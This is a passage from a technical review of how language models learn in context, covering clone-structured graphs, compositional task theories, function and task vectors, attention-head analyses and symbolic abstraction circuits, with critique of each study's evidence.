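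The detailed results in the preprint by Swaminathan and colleagues show that the demonstrations contributed almost nothing. For contexts of 10 tokens, the larger graph was 97.5% accurate with no demonstrations and 97.8% accurate with 64. For contexts of 3 tokens, accuracy fell from 53% to 47%. Apparently, a long unfinished test item was enough to identify the concept, and when the item was short, the jumps between demonstrations did some harm. So the experiment shows that the graph can recognize a familiar kind of text, but it barely tests learning from examples.

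The second, more relevant experiment used training text containing 13 algorithms for lists and small matrices, such as reversing a list, repeating each element or transposing a matrix. Each algorithm came with five differently worded instructions and many worked examples. One set of 100 test prompts contained an instruction and a new input. The other contained one solved example and a new input, with no instruction. All the test lists and matrices consisted of tokens that had not appeared in training.

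Swaminathan and colleagues varied the model's capacity by changing the number of clones per token relative to the number of distinct contexts the token appeared in during training.

| Clones relative to contexts | Correct with an instruction | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% |

The largest model reversed lists correctly every time when given the instruction and 88% of the time when given an example. It was worst at moving the columns of a matrix, scoring 17% with the instruction and 50% with an example. The scores for single algorithms are rough because the 100 prompts were spread over 13 algorithms, but the overall trend is clear. Swaminathan and colleagues compare the trend to how abilities appear in language models as they grow, since the more complex algorithms needed more clones.

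For the third experiment, they trained a graph on ordinary English and gave it five prompts, each containing a word new to it. One prompt mentioned finding life on other "terras". The model bound the word to the clones for "planets" and could then use it to complete "seven other ... also go around the sun". The model succeeded on all five prompts, but five chosen examples only illustrate the ability and don't measure its reliability.

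### Why retrieval is not enough

The claim that the Bayesian account is incomplete rests on the algorithm tasks. Swaminathan and colleagues examined two prompts before any rebinding, one with an example of reversal and the other with an example of a forward shift. The brackets and separators narrowed the 13 algorithms to three, but the model's estimate of the hidden states was the same for both prompts. The distinguishing information was in the order of tokens that none of the learned algorithms had emitted. A model that can only infer which familiar process produced these tokens has little basis for choosing one, because all of the processes make the tokens about equally improbable.

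A Bayesian can reply that $\theta$ in the formula may stand for a schema together with its bindings. The formula then doesn't change, and expectation-maximization becomes a way of searching for the combination that best explains the prompt. This reply seems right, so the objection applies only to versions of the account with a fixed list of concepts tied to particular tokens. Xie and colleagues themselves suggested that a model might handle some unseen concepts by separating meaning from syntactic operations such as copying and reordering.

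All 13 algorithms were in the training text, so the model was rebinding schemas it had already learned rather than forming new ones. If people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments formed the convergence principle by comparing two stories, they did something this model doesn't do. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that rebinding the transitions as well as the tokens could link schemas in new ways, but they left that for future work.

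### Building new tasks from old operations

In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) replace the fixed list of tasks with an open-ended one. They assume that text comes from a grammar that combines reusable operations, such as naming a country's capital or repeating a statement for several objects. A few-shot prompt is an unusual document, but it has a short description in which one operation is applied to one object after another. An ideal predictor gives this description more weight than longer ones, such as one that alternates between capitals and largest cities or treats the prompt as a random string.

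Their main theorem concerns the total number of errors when the predictor answers after no demonstrations, after one, after two, and so on, for $n$ test items in all. On average over the choice of objects,

$$\text{total errors} \le \mathcal{O}\left(R_n + D[\tau_\phi]\right)$$

The term $D[\tau_\phi]$ is the description length of the task $\phi$, meaning the number of nodes in the tree that generates it from the grammar. The iteration complexity $R_n$ measures how much more complex it is to repeat an operation for $n$ objects than to perform it once. If the grammar has a simple loop, $R_n$ can be as small as 1 for every $n$. The expected total number of errors then has a ceiling that doesn't rise with the length of the prompt. The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so we can't use it to predict how many demonstrations a real task needs, but it implies that tasks with longer descriptions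 may need more.

The bound is useful only if $R_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, which depends on the structure of the language. In a plain context-free grammar, which generates the parts of a sentence independently, $R_n$ is infinite for more than one object. Natural languages have constructions that go beyond such a grammar, as in "Ann ordered soup, Bob salad and Eve fish", which applies one relation to three pairs. The theory also assumes that the grammar gives every string some probability and that the predictor has unlimited data and capacity. The operations include world knowledge, so "capital of" can count as a single building block.

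According to Hahn and Goyal, the proposal by Xie and colleagues implicitly relies on a version of the same assumption. Xie and colleagues' hidden Markov models stay within one concept for a whole document, so biographies of different people tend to follow one another in training, and such a sequence already repeats one operation over different objects.

Hahn and Goyal tested the theory on transformers with 14 to 85 million weights. They invented a world of 30 objects and 10 functions that map one object to another, and generated training text with random programs that contained loops, variables and conditions. The largest model learned to apply a function from examples almost perfectly, though its accuracy at sorting items into two classes was merely above chance. The same model could not do the tasks when trained on text like GINC instead. When smaller models were trained on text without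 loops, or without the instruction that introduces new variables, in-context learning disappeared, as the theory implies.

Two of the functions never appeared in the same training program. Accuracy hardly fell on most tasks that required both, so the models could combine knowledge from separate documents. But even the largest model failed when it had to apply one function to the result of the other in a single step, though it succeeded when the demonstrations included the intermediate result.

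In a three-layer model, attention heads in the top layer attended to earlier tokens that had the same structural role as the token to be predicted, meaning that the same line of the program had produced them. When Hahn and Goyal restricted these heads to those tokens, the model's predictions improved. Restricting heads in other layers in the same way made the predictions worse. The top layer therefore works much like an induction head, except that it matches roles instead of tokens, which the lower layers must identify first. In this model, at least, similarity and schemas are successive stages of one process. Structure repeats within each training document far more than it does in ordinary text, which may make such heads easier to learn here than in a language model.

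### From the graph to transformers

The main weakness of Swaminathan and colleagues' account is that its evidence comes from a model that is not a transformer, and rebinding changes that model's emission table, which it learned in training. They answer that a network with fixed weights could carry out the few updates one after another in its activations. They conjecture that a transformer's layers contain many templates that mix positions with content, and that the templates that best match the prompt determine what the model copies into its answer. This is plausible, since attention can match on position as well as content, but they identify no such templates in a trained transformer.

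Similar performance is weak evidence that two models work the same way. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with a modified one that had to pass its information through a small set of discrete codes. In simulated 3D rooms, both predicted the next observation 99.8% of the time. The modified transformer yielded an almost exact map of each room, and routes planned with it were 3% longer than the shortest ones. Routes planned with the ordinary transformer were about 16 times too long. A transformer can evidently predict very well without containing the clean, usable graph that the schema account describes.

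Later research on clone-structured graphs has mostly focused on navigation and neuroscience. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) adapts the graphs to learn maps from images. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses the graphs to model how the frontal cortex represents the abstract structure of a task.

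Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, show that a modified transformer can fill templates. In one of their examples, the prompt pairs the input "GBq3 x" with the output "x x" and then gives the input "GBq3 a", for which the answer should be "a a". They wrote a symbolic program that extracts the template from the example and inserts the new symbols, and compiled it into the transformer's weights. Unlike the clone-structured graph, this network gets its template from the prompt, so it comes closer to schema induction in the strict sense. But Smolensky and colleagues designed every connection themselves, so they show only that such a network is possible and leave open whether training produces anything similar. A symbolic circuit in the language model Llama3-70B bears more directly on that question.

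Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, looked for the two components in eight transformers and one model of another type, with 370 million to 13 billion weights. In prompts that paired names with sports, Kim replaced the output of a late MLP at the last position with its output from another prompt. The effect of the demonstrations survived in full when the other prompt was also about sports, but less than 1% of it survived when the other prompt was about a different category. Kim interprets this output as a schema for the task, similar to function vectors. To move a particular binding, such as Tim with basketball instead of tennis, Kim replaced the whole residual stream at the last position, and the answer changed to match 62% of the time.

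Kim concludes that schema and binding are separate mechanisms, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion. A late MLP that simply made all sports words more probable would pass the first test without representing any roles. Kim gives the layer of the second patch for only one model, where it came after layer 22 of 24. The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, and moving an answer from one prompt to another doesn't show that the model produced it by filling a slot.

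## Representations of the task inside language models

If a language model extracts a schema from a few-shot prompt, some activation should represent the task separately from the demonstrations. Copying that activation into the model as it processes a prompt without demonstrations should then make it do the task. In 2023, two groups independently showed that this often works, though researchers still disagree about what the activation represents.

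### Moving a task to another prompt

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for attention heads whose output represents the task. For the task of naming capitals, they ran GPT-J on prompts that paired countries with their capitals, and averaged each head's output at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. They then used activation patching on prompts with the capitals shuffled among the demonstrations, which gave the model less information about the task. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, instead of a single saved activation, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

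They did this for all 448 heads and many tasks, and kept the ten heads with the largest average effect. Most of the ten are in early-middle layers, and at the last position they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads, and $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on prompts for task $t$. The ten heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ.

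Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt that contained only a test item. With the vector for capitals, the model named the right capital 83% of the time. Adding the vectors at layer 9 of 28 raised GPT-J's average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where they used 100 heads, average accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These averages count only test items that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers further computation in subsequent layers rather than containing the answer itself.

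Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) used a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They ran a few-shot prompt and saved the whole residual stream at the last position after some layer. They then used it to overwrite the residual stream at the same layer in a prompt with only a test item. The few-shot prompt ended with a dummy test item, so the saved activation, which they called a task vector, could not contain anything about the real one. Of the layers they tried, an intermediate one worked best, at a similar depth in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. The table shows some of their results for the 13-billion-weight model.

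| Task | Test item alone | With the task vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Last letter in a list | 7% | 70% | 92% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Across 18 tasks and several models, patching in task vectors without demonstrations kept about 80% to 90% of few-shot accuracy. Hendel and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on the vector when it could use demonstrations instead. They gave the model demonstrations of picking the last letter in a list but patched in the vector for picking the first letter, and it picked the first letter 78% of the time. This is better evidence that the model relies on the vector than the results without demonstrations, because later layers could still have attended to the demonstrations and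 mostly didn't follow them.

### What the vector contains

Todd and colleagues tested whether a function vector works only by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. They first converted the vectors directly into token probabilities. The vector for capitals favored "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for antonyms favored words like "negate". They then built substitute vectors that matched the originals only on the 100 most probable tokens. For capitals, the substitute was 58% accurate, compared with 83% for the original. For antonyms, it was 5% accurate, compared with 48%. A preference for certain words therefore explains much of the effect for capitals but very little of it for antonyms.

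The vectors can also be combined, to some extent. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for naming the first item's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should be a vector for naming the last item's capital. In GPT-J, it got 60% of the answers right, compared with 32% for ten demonstrations of the same task. This is consistent with the assumption in Hahn and Goyal's theory that the model builds tasks from reusable operations. But a vector composed in the same way for translating the last word into French was 6% accurate, compared with 45% for demonstrations.

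*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) reports that the vector is close to a sum of separate contributions, one from each demonstration in the prompt, and that attention gives more weight to demonstrations that help settle which task the prompt contains. This sum has much the same form as kernel regression, but the model averages evidence about the task instead of answers. Averaging evidence can work for the prompt about capitals, where a vote among answers can't, because the evidence only has to establish the task, and in-weights learning can supply "Cairo". The attention weights also seem to depend on how informative a demonstration is, not only on how closely it resembles the test item. So averaging and schemas could belong to the same mechanism, in which the model forms a representation of the task by averaging.

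### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads. They studied twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave each head an induction score from the test with repeated random tokens and a function-vector score from the patching test with shuffled answers. They counted the top 2% on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

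In seven of the models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. In most models, though, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Researchers who remove induction heads are therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads too, and may wrongly attribute the effect of losing those heads to induction heads.

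Yin and Steinhardt tested induction heads and function-vector heads separately by removing each kind while sparing the top heads of the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over many tasks, and they removed between 1% and 20% of all heads. They measured few-shot accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 tasks not used to identify the heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

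The result was different for the score that Olsson and colleagues used, which is the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads hurt this score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. Much of the apparent conflict with earlier research therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

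One weakness is that function-vector heads are selected by how well their output restores correct answers in a few-shot prompt, so we should expect removing them to lower few-shot accuracy. Testing on new tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a selection method that doesn't use the answers. It ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts differs from what one would expect on ordinary text. In Gemma-2-2B, different sets of prompts for the same task had seven to ten of their top ten heads in common.

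In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with something else. If so, those with low induction scores should matter less, but removing them did considerable harm.

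They did not test whether function-vector heads could form without the earlier stage. The closest evidence comes from Şahin and colleagues, whose copy-suppressed model learned abstractive tasks about as well as a normal one. Literal copying is therefore probably not a necessary step, though fuzzier matching could be.

The published version of Webb, Holyoak and Lu's suggestion about analogical reasoning cites only induction heads as evidence of similarity mechanisms. If induction heads contribute little to few-shot accuracy in models with over a billion weights, they give the suggestion little support. The suggestion could still be right, because a function-vector head must find the demonstrations' answers, and may do so by matching their place in the prompt's pattern. A test with random tokens would also miss a head that matches only by meaning. When a prompt uses invented labels, the model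 has to copy the label from somewhere, and Gao and Gao found heads that do this by matching classes. The evidence for similarity would have to come from heads like these.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Capitals, antonyms and translations all occur in ordinary text, so the model already knows these tasks and only needs to identify which one the prompt calls for. Researchers call this task recognition. In task learning, the model instead works out from the demonstrations which inputs go with which answers. Pan and colleagues proposed this distinction in 2023, based on experiments that changed the labels in demonstrations.

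In the best-known experiment of this kind, Min and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations with random labels helped models almost as much as demonstrations with correct ones. Random labels, such as "positive" or "negative" assigned to movie reviews at random, test only one of the two abilities, so the result does not establish that models hardly learn from demonstrations.

| Labels in the demonstrations | A model that only recognizes the task | A model that only learns from the pairings |
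|---|---|---|
| Correct | Answers correctly | Answers correctly |
| Random | Still answers correctly | Guesses |
| Consistently flipped | Ignores the flip | Flips its answers |
| Invented, such as "foo" and "bar" | Guesses between them | Answers correctly |

Random labels give a model no mapping from inputs to labels to learn, so good performance with them shows that the model can recognize the task, but not that it can't learn. Flipped and invented labels test learning, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments large models followed flipped labels more readily than small ones. Min and colleagues' result is still evidence of recognition, but it doesn't support the broader claim that how inputs are paired with labels is unimportant, least of all for larger models.

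Todd and colleagues' results with shuffled prompts are consistent with this account. On test items that the models always got right with correct demonstrations, shuffling the demonstrations' answers reduced accuracy to 39% in GPT-J and 52% in the largest Llama 2. With no demonstrations, accuracy was only 5.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Shuffled answers still show what kind of answer is expected, such as a capital city, and a model can often infer the task from that.

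In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for separate attention heads behind task recognition and task learning, mainly in classification tasks. They defined recognition narrowly, as identifying the set of possible labels. A head scores high on recognition if its output at the last position points strongly toward the labels as a group, and high on learning if it favors the correct label over the others. The two groups of heads overlapped little. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning. Induction heads apparently contribute mostly by making all the labels in the prompt more likely, while other heads determine which one the model favors.

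Yang and colleagues also argue that task vectors work because they contain the output of recognition heads. If so, a successful task vector is evidence that the model has identified a task, not that it has induced a new one. The vector for capitals also fits this interpretation. It works for countries that weren't in the demonstrations, but only because the model learned their capitals in training. A vector would show schema induction in the strict sense only if it carried a pattern the model could not have known beforehand, such as the code of months, colors, animals and fruit, and worked on new words.

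### Task category and particular pairings

Kim, whose patching experiments separated a "schema" from a "binding", claims to have evidence of this kind. Moving the output of a late MLP from a prompt about foods into a prompt about sports shifted the model toward food words in 100% of trials, while moving a pairing succeeded in 62%. Kim takes the gap as a sign that models store schemas and bindings in different ways, but the measures aren't comparable. The first counts any increase in the probability of a list of 50 food words, while the second requires one exact word to be the model's top prediction.

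Kim also argues that the schema can't be a memory from training, because the method worked for arbitrary pairings of letters with numbers. But the example given pairs A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, which is alphabetical order and so not clearly arbitrary. Kim classed such pairings as unfamiliar because the models rarely gave the right number without demonstrations. A model that learned the alphabet in training might still fail that test, because a letter alone doesn't indicate that the task is to give its position.

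Kim found a stronger result with animal sounds. Adding a late MLP output from a few-shot prompt to a prompt without demonstrations raised the probability of the correct sound in Llama-2-7B from 0.3% to 68.5%. A general preference for animal sounds would probably not raise the correct one that far, so the vector seems to do more than select a category of words, at least for this task.

The explanation of the failed pairings is much less secure. It rests on 11 failures in a model with 1.3 billion weights, and in eight of them the model copied the answer from another demonstration. Kim also compares pairings the model already favored with pairings it didn't, and reports success rates of 83.3% and 41.7%, but assigns the higher rate to the favored pairings in one place and to the unfavored ones in another. The models are fairly small, and the tasks are one-step mappings between words or symbols,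 so even the better-supported results may not extend to larger models or harder tasks.

Kim places the task in late MLPs, about 75% to 92% of the way through the network, rather than in attention heads. Kim's evidence is that removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most 4.2%, and that Mamba, a model without attention, showed the same concentration in late layers. The head-removal result is weak evidence because a function vector combines the output of many heads, and backup heads can hide the loss of one. Both locations may well be right, since attention has to bring information about the task to the last position, and later MLPs could then use it to raise the probability of suitable answers. In that case, Todd and colleagues found the information that attention carries to the last position, and Kim found its effects in later layers.

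### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested tasks that run in two directions. In one, the demonstrations turn "a" into "A" and "B" into "b", so the model must swap the case of each letter. Llama-7B did this perfectly with ten demonstrations. With task vectors, its accuracy was 91% for capitalizing alone and 99% for lowercasing alone, but 55% for the two-way task. On that task, the model with the vector usually produced the right letter but got its case right only about half the time.

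Dong and colleagues explain this by proposing that a task vector acts like a single demonstration, blended from all those in the prompt. In a simplified transformer without the softmax, a single demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and answer $\bar{y}$ gives the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x)$$

The prediction is a multiple of $\bar{y}$ for any test item $x$. If the rule turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", the vectors for both letters must be multiples of the same vector, which is possible only if they are identical or exact opposites. Copying and antonyms roughly fit these exceptions, and task vectors handled them well, with 98% accuracy on copying and 73% on antonyms.

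Taken literally, the argument would also rule out simple capitalization. Its formula would give every letter the same capital, apart from a scaling factor, yet the real vectors capitalized letters correctly 91% of the time. Most of that ability must come from something the formula leaves out, probably what the model learned in training. A simpler explanation for the failure on two-way tasks is that the vector is formed with a dummy test item, which prevents any comparison between the real test item and the demonstrations. In a normal prompt, a model can look at a capital "D" and give more weight to demonstrations that start from capitals. A vector formed without the "D" can't include that choice. If this is right, a representation of the task is not enough for two-way tasks, and similarity to particular demonstrations still matters.

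Other tasks are hard to capture in a vector for different reasons. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better. The exceptions were counting the colors or the fruits in a list of three words, where even vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy. When an answer had several parts, each requiring a different operation, the vector encoded only the first. Representations of the later parts formed at the commas between them, just before the model needed them.

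Li and colleagues could identify a prompt's task from the activations at almost any token after the first demonstration, but patching generally transferred the task only from the token immediately before the answer. So information that an experimenter can decode from an activation may not affect the model's behavior.

In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar limit in language. The vectors restored about 90% of few-shot performance in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B when the task was to find the negating word in a sentence, but between 0% and 50% when the task was to find which part of the sentence the negation applies to. Longer answers may partly explain the drop, but the vectors also did poorly when the model had to give only the last word of that part. Qwen3-4B could often do this second task from demonstrations,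 with 76% accuracy in one format, so the prompt provided something that the vector lacked.

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, go further and argue that no single position carries the task. They left the demonstrations in the prompt and patched either the last token of the demonstrations or the first token of the test item, and the task never changed. This doesn't contradict the other groups' results, because those groups found vectors that transfer at a different position, the token just before the answer. When Cheng and Zhang patched all the demonstrations' answers at once, in layer 8 of a 28-layer Llama model, the model capitalized words in a prompt that demonstrated repeating them, with 94% success. But only 7 of 56 pairs of tasks reached 50%, and the method failed between two versions of capitalization when one of them put a period after the answer. The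 activations at that layer may represent the form of the answer more than the operation that produces it.

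## Abstract variables computed from relations of similarity

A function vector can make a model do a task it knows from training, but this doesn't explain how a model handles tokens that nothing in its training connects. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this with simple patterns of arbitrary tokens, mainly in Llama-3.1 70B, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Their explanation joins the similarity view and the schema view. The model compares the tokens within each demonstration, and the results of these comparisons become the roles of a schema. One of their prompts was:

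```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The carets only separate the tokens. Both demonstrations follow the pattern ABA, in which the last token repeats the first, so the answer is "ks". If they had followed ABB, the answer would have been "ixe". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random and never repeated a token across lines of a prompt. With two demonstrations, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for randomly copying one of the two tokens in the last line.

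Simpler mechanisms fail on this prompt. The earlier carets came before "ilege", "iac", "yi" and "ptest", so an induction head that matches the caret can only promote wrong tokens. A vote among the demonstrations' answers would yield "iac" or "ptest". In-weights learning can't supply the answer as it does "Cairo", because no stored fact connects "ks" with "ixe". Psychologists have used such patterns for the same reason, as when Gary Marcus and colleagues argued in 1999 that seven-month-old infants learn rules.

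### Passing on position in place of identity

The hypothesis comes from a modified transformer that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023) describe in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*. The value vectors of an ordinary attention head come from the tokens themselves, so its output, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, mixes information about how tokens are related with information about what they are. The Abstractor makes the same comparisons but replaces the value vectors:

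$$A_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, s_j$$

The vector $s_j$, which Altabaa and colleagues call a symbol, identifies an object without describing it. In the simplest version, it encodes only the object's position.

Suppose a head compares the third token of a line with each of the two before it, scoring identical tokens 4 and different ones 0. If one of the two matches, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.98 and the other 0.02. For "iac ilege iac", the output is $0.98\,s_1 + 0.02\,s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ represent the first and second positions. The output for "ptest yi ptest" is the same vector, although the two lines have no token in common. For an ABB line, the second token gets the larger weight, so the output is mostly $s_2$. The head uses the similarity between tokens to produce an output that encodes the position of the match but not which token matched.

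*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes a general principle, the relational bottleneck, in which later parts of the network receive the relations between objects but not the features of each object. It reviews an experiment in which networks learned patterns like ABA from pictures and then had to apply them to new pictures. When 95 of the 100 objects were missing from training, only a network with a relational bottleneck did well, and a standard transformer was among those that failed. Altabaa and colleagues found a similar advantage when networks learned to sort ten random objects. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than either a standard transformer or an otherwise identical model that used ordinary attention instead of relational attention.

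A standard transformer has no such restriction built in, but its value matrices can discard a token's identity and copy only its position. Yang and colleagues proposed that some heads learn to do this when trained on text.

### The proposed circuit

They call these heads symbol abstraction heads. In the prompt above, such a head finds the earlier token identical to the last token of each demonstration and copies that earlier token's position in the line, which marks the last token as an A. At the final caret, where the model has to answer, symbolic induction heads then attend to the last token of each demonstration and copy its role, so the residual stream at the caret encodes that an A should come next. Finally, retrieval heads find the A in the unfinished line and copy the token itself.

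| Head | Layers | Attends from | Attends to | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Last token of a demonstration | The earlier identical token | Its position, which gives the role A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | Final caret | Last token of each demonstration | The role A |
| Retrieval | Late | Final caret | "ks" | The token "ks" |

The retrieval step works only if the model has already bound "ks" to the role A. Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at "ks", much as Feng and Steinhardt had proposed for binding a person to an attribute. Since "ks" hasn't been repeated yet, the model can assign it this role only because it comes first in its line. In this task, then, "A" means little more than "the first token", and one could describe the schema as an instruction to copy the first or second token. This schema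 is still abstract because it applies to any tokens, but it is about the smallest one possible.

### Separating the role from the token

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues had to distinguish activations that represent a role from activations that represent a token. They paired the prompt above with another one made from the same tokens:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
```

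This prompt follows ABB, but its demonstrations end in the same tokens as those in the ABA prompt, and its answer is also "ks". Suppose we copy an activation from this prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activation represents only a token, the model should still answer "ks". If it represents the role B, the model should choose the B in the ABA prompt's last line, which is "ixe". Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, an activation that represented only the answer couldn't produce it.

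For the opposite test, they kept the ABA demonstrations and changed only the last line, to "ixe ^ ks ^". The role of the answer is still A, but the token is now "ixe", so only an activation that represents the token should change the prediction. They scored each patch by

$$s = \big[\ell^*(\text{ixe}) - \ell^*(\text{ks})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{ixe}) - \ell(\text{ks})\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token before the final softmax, and $\ell^*$ is that score after patching. A result of 1 means the patch multiplied the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7.

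In the role test, patching worked in early layers at the last token of each demonstration and in middle layers at the final caret. In the token test, it worked in later layers at the final caret. When Yang and colleagues patched heads one at a time, fairly few of the model's 5,120 heads had significant effects, and the sets of heads for these three cases barely overlapped.

The order of the first two stages is weak evidence. Almost any account in which demonstrations matter would predict an early effect at the demonstrations and a later one at the final caret, because information has to leave the demonstrations before it can affect the caret. The switch to "ixe" is better evidence, and so is the finding that roles and tokens depend on different heads at the same caret.

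The attention patterns also fit the account. The symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first in ABA lines and to the second in ABB lines. The other two kinds of head also attended mainly where the account predicts. The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads had sharper patterns in the second demonstration than in the first.

### What the heads represent

Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across prompts in which the same tokens filled different roles. A head's outputs should be similar whenever the role is the same if it represents roles, or whenever the token is the same if it represents tokens. The table gives the correlation between the measured similarities and each prediction.

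| Output of | Prediction for roles | Prediction for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads therefore keep some information about the token, which an Abstractor would discard entirely. But a simple classifier could read the role from their outputs with 98.6% accuracy on tokens it had never been trained on, so part of the output represents the role in the same way for all tokens. Accuracy was 98.1% for the symbolic induction heads. When the model answered wrongly, the outputs of both kinds of head matched the prediction for roles less well, though the difference was small for the symbol abstraction heads (0.47, against 0.52 when the model answered correctly).

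Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic process exactly or only approximates one. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) expect networks in general to fall somewhere between implementing a traditional symbolic system and working in a completely different way. The traces of token identity in these outputs fit that expectation.

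Symbolic induction heads might find the right place by matching the current role to an earlier occurrence, much as ordinary induction heads match tokens, or by matching positions across lines. Both methods give the same result for ABA and ABB, so Yang and colleagues also tested longer patterns (AABA, ABCB and ABCC). The heads' query and key vectors correlated more strongly with position in the line (0.63 and 0.73) than with the preceding role (0.33 and 0.29). The heads therefore seem to align slots, which is closer to filling in a template than to predicting a sequence of roles step by step.

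To test whether the model needs the heads, the researchers removed them, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. They measured only performance on this task, so some of the removed heads may also have more general functions.

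### Relation to induction heads and function vectors

Symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in the model, a head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated at only 0.11 with its score on the test with repeated random tokens, but at 0.86 with its function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads, so in this task the function vector carries the role that should come next.

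Function-vector scores measured at the last token of each demonstration, instead of at the final caret, correlated with the scores of the symbol abstraction heads (0.47) but hardly at all with those of the symbolic induction heads (0.06). This suggests that the model infers the pattern separately in each demonstration, and that the symbolic induction heads then combine the results.

Symbol abstraction heads could supply the step from similarity to schemas, so they support a link between the two better than the induction heads that Webb, Holyoak and Lu cited. Taylor Webb is an author of both papers. The similarity is unusual, however, because the model compares tokens within each demonstration, unlike in kernel regression, and the two demonstrations share the result of that comparison.

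Yang and colleagues looked for the same heads in twelve other models, using ten demonstrations. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, solved the task almost perfectly and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion weights, did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. The researchers suggest the mechanism may require a certain model size or amount of training data. The GPT-2 models are both smaller and older, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and training data.

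### Training networks from scratch

Li and Webb (2026) separated these factors in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training networks on such patterns alone. Each prompt had one demonstration and an incomplete test item. Given "tok13 tok49 tok49 tok7 tok22", for example, the network had to predict "tok22" as the sixth token. Their standard network had the same design as the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

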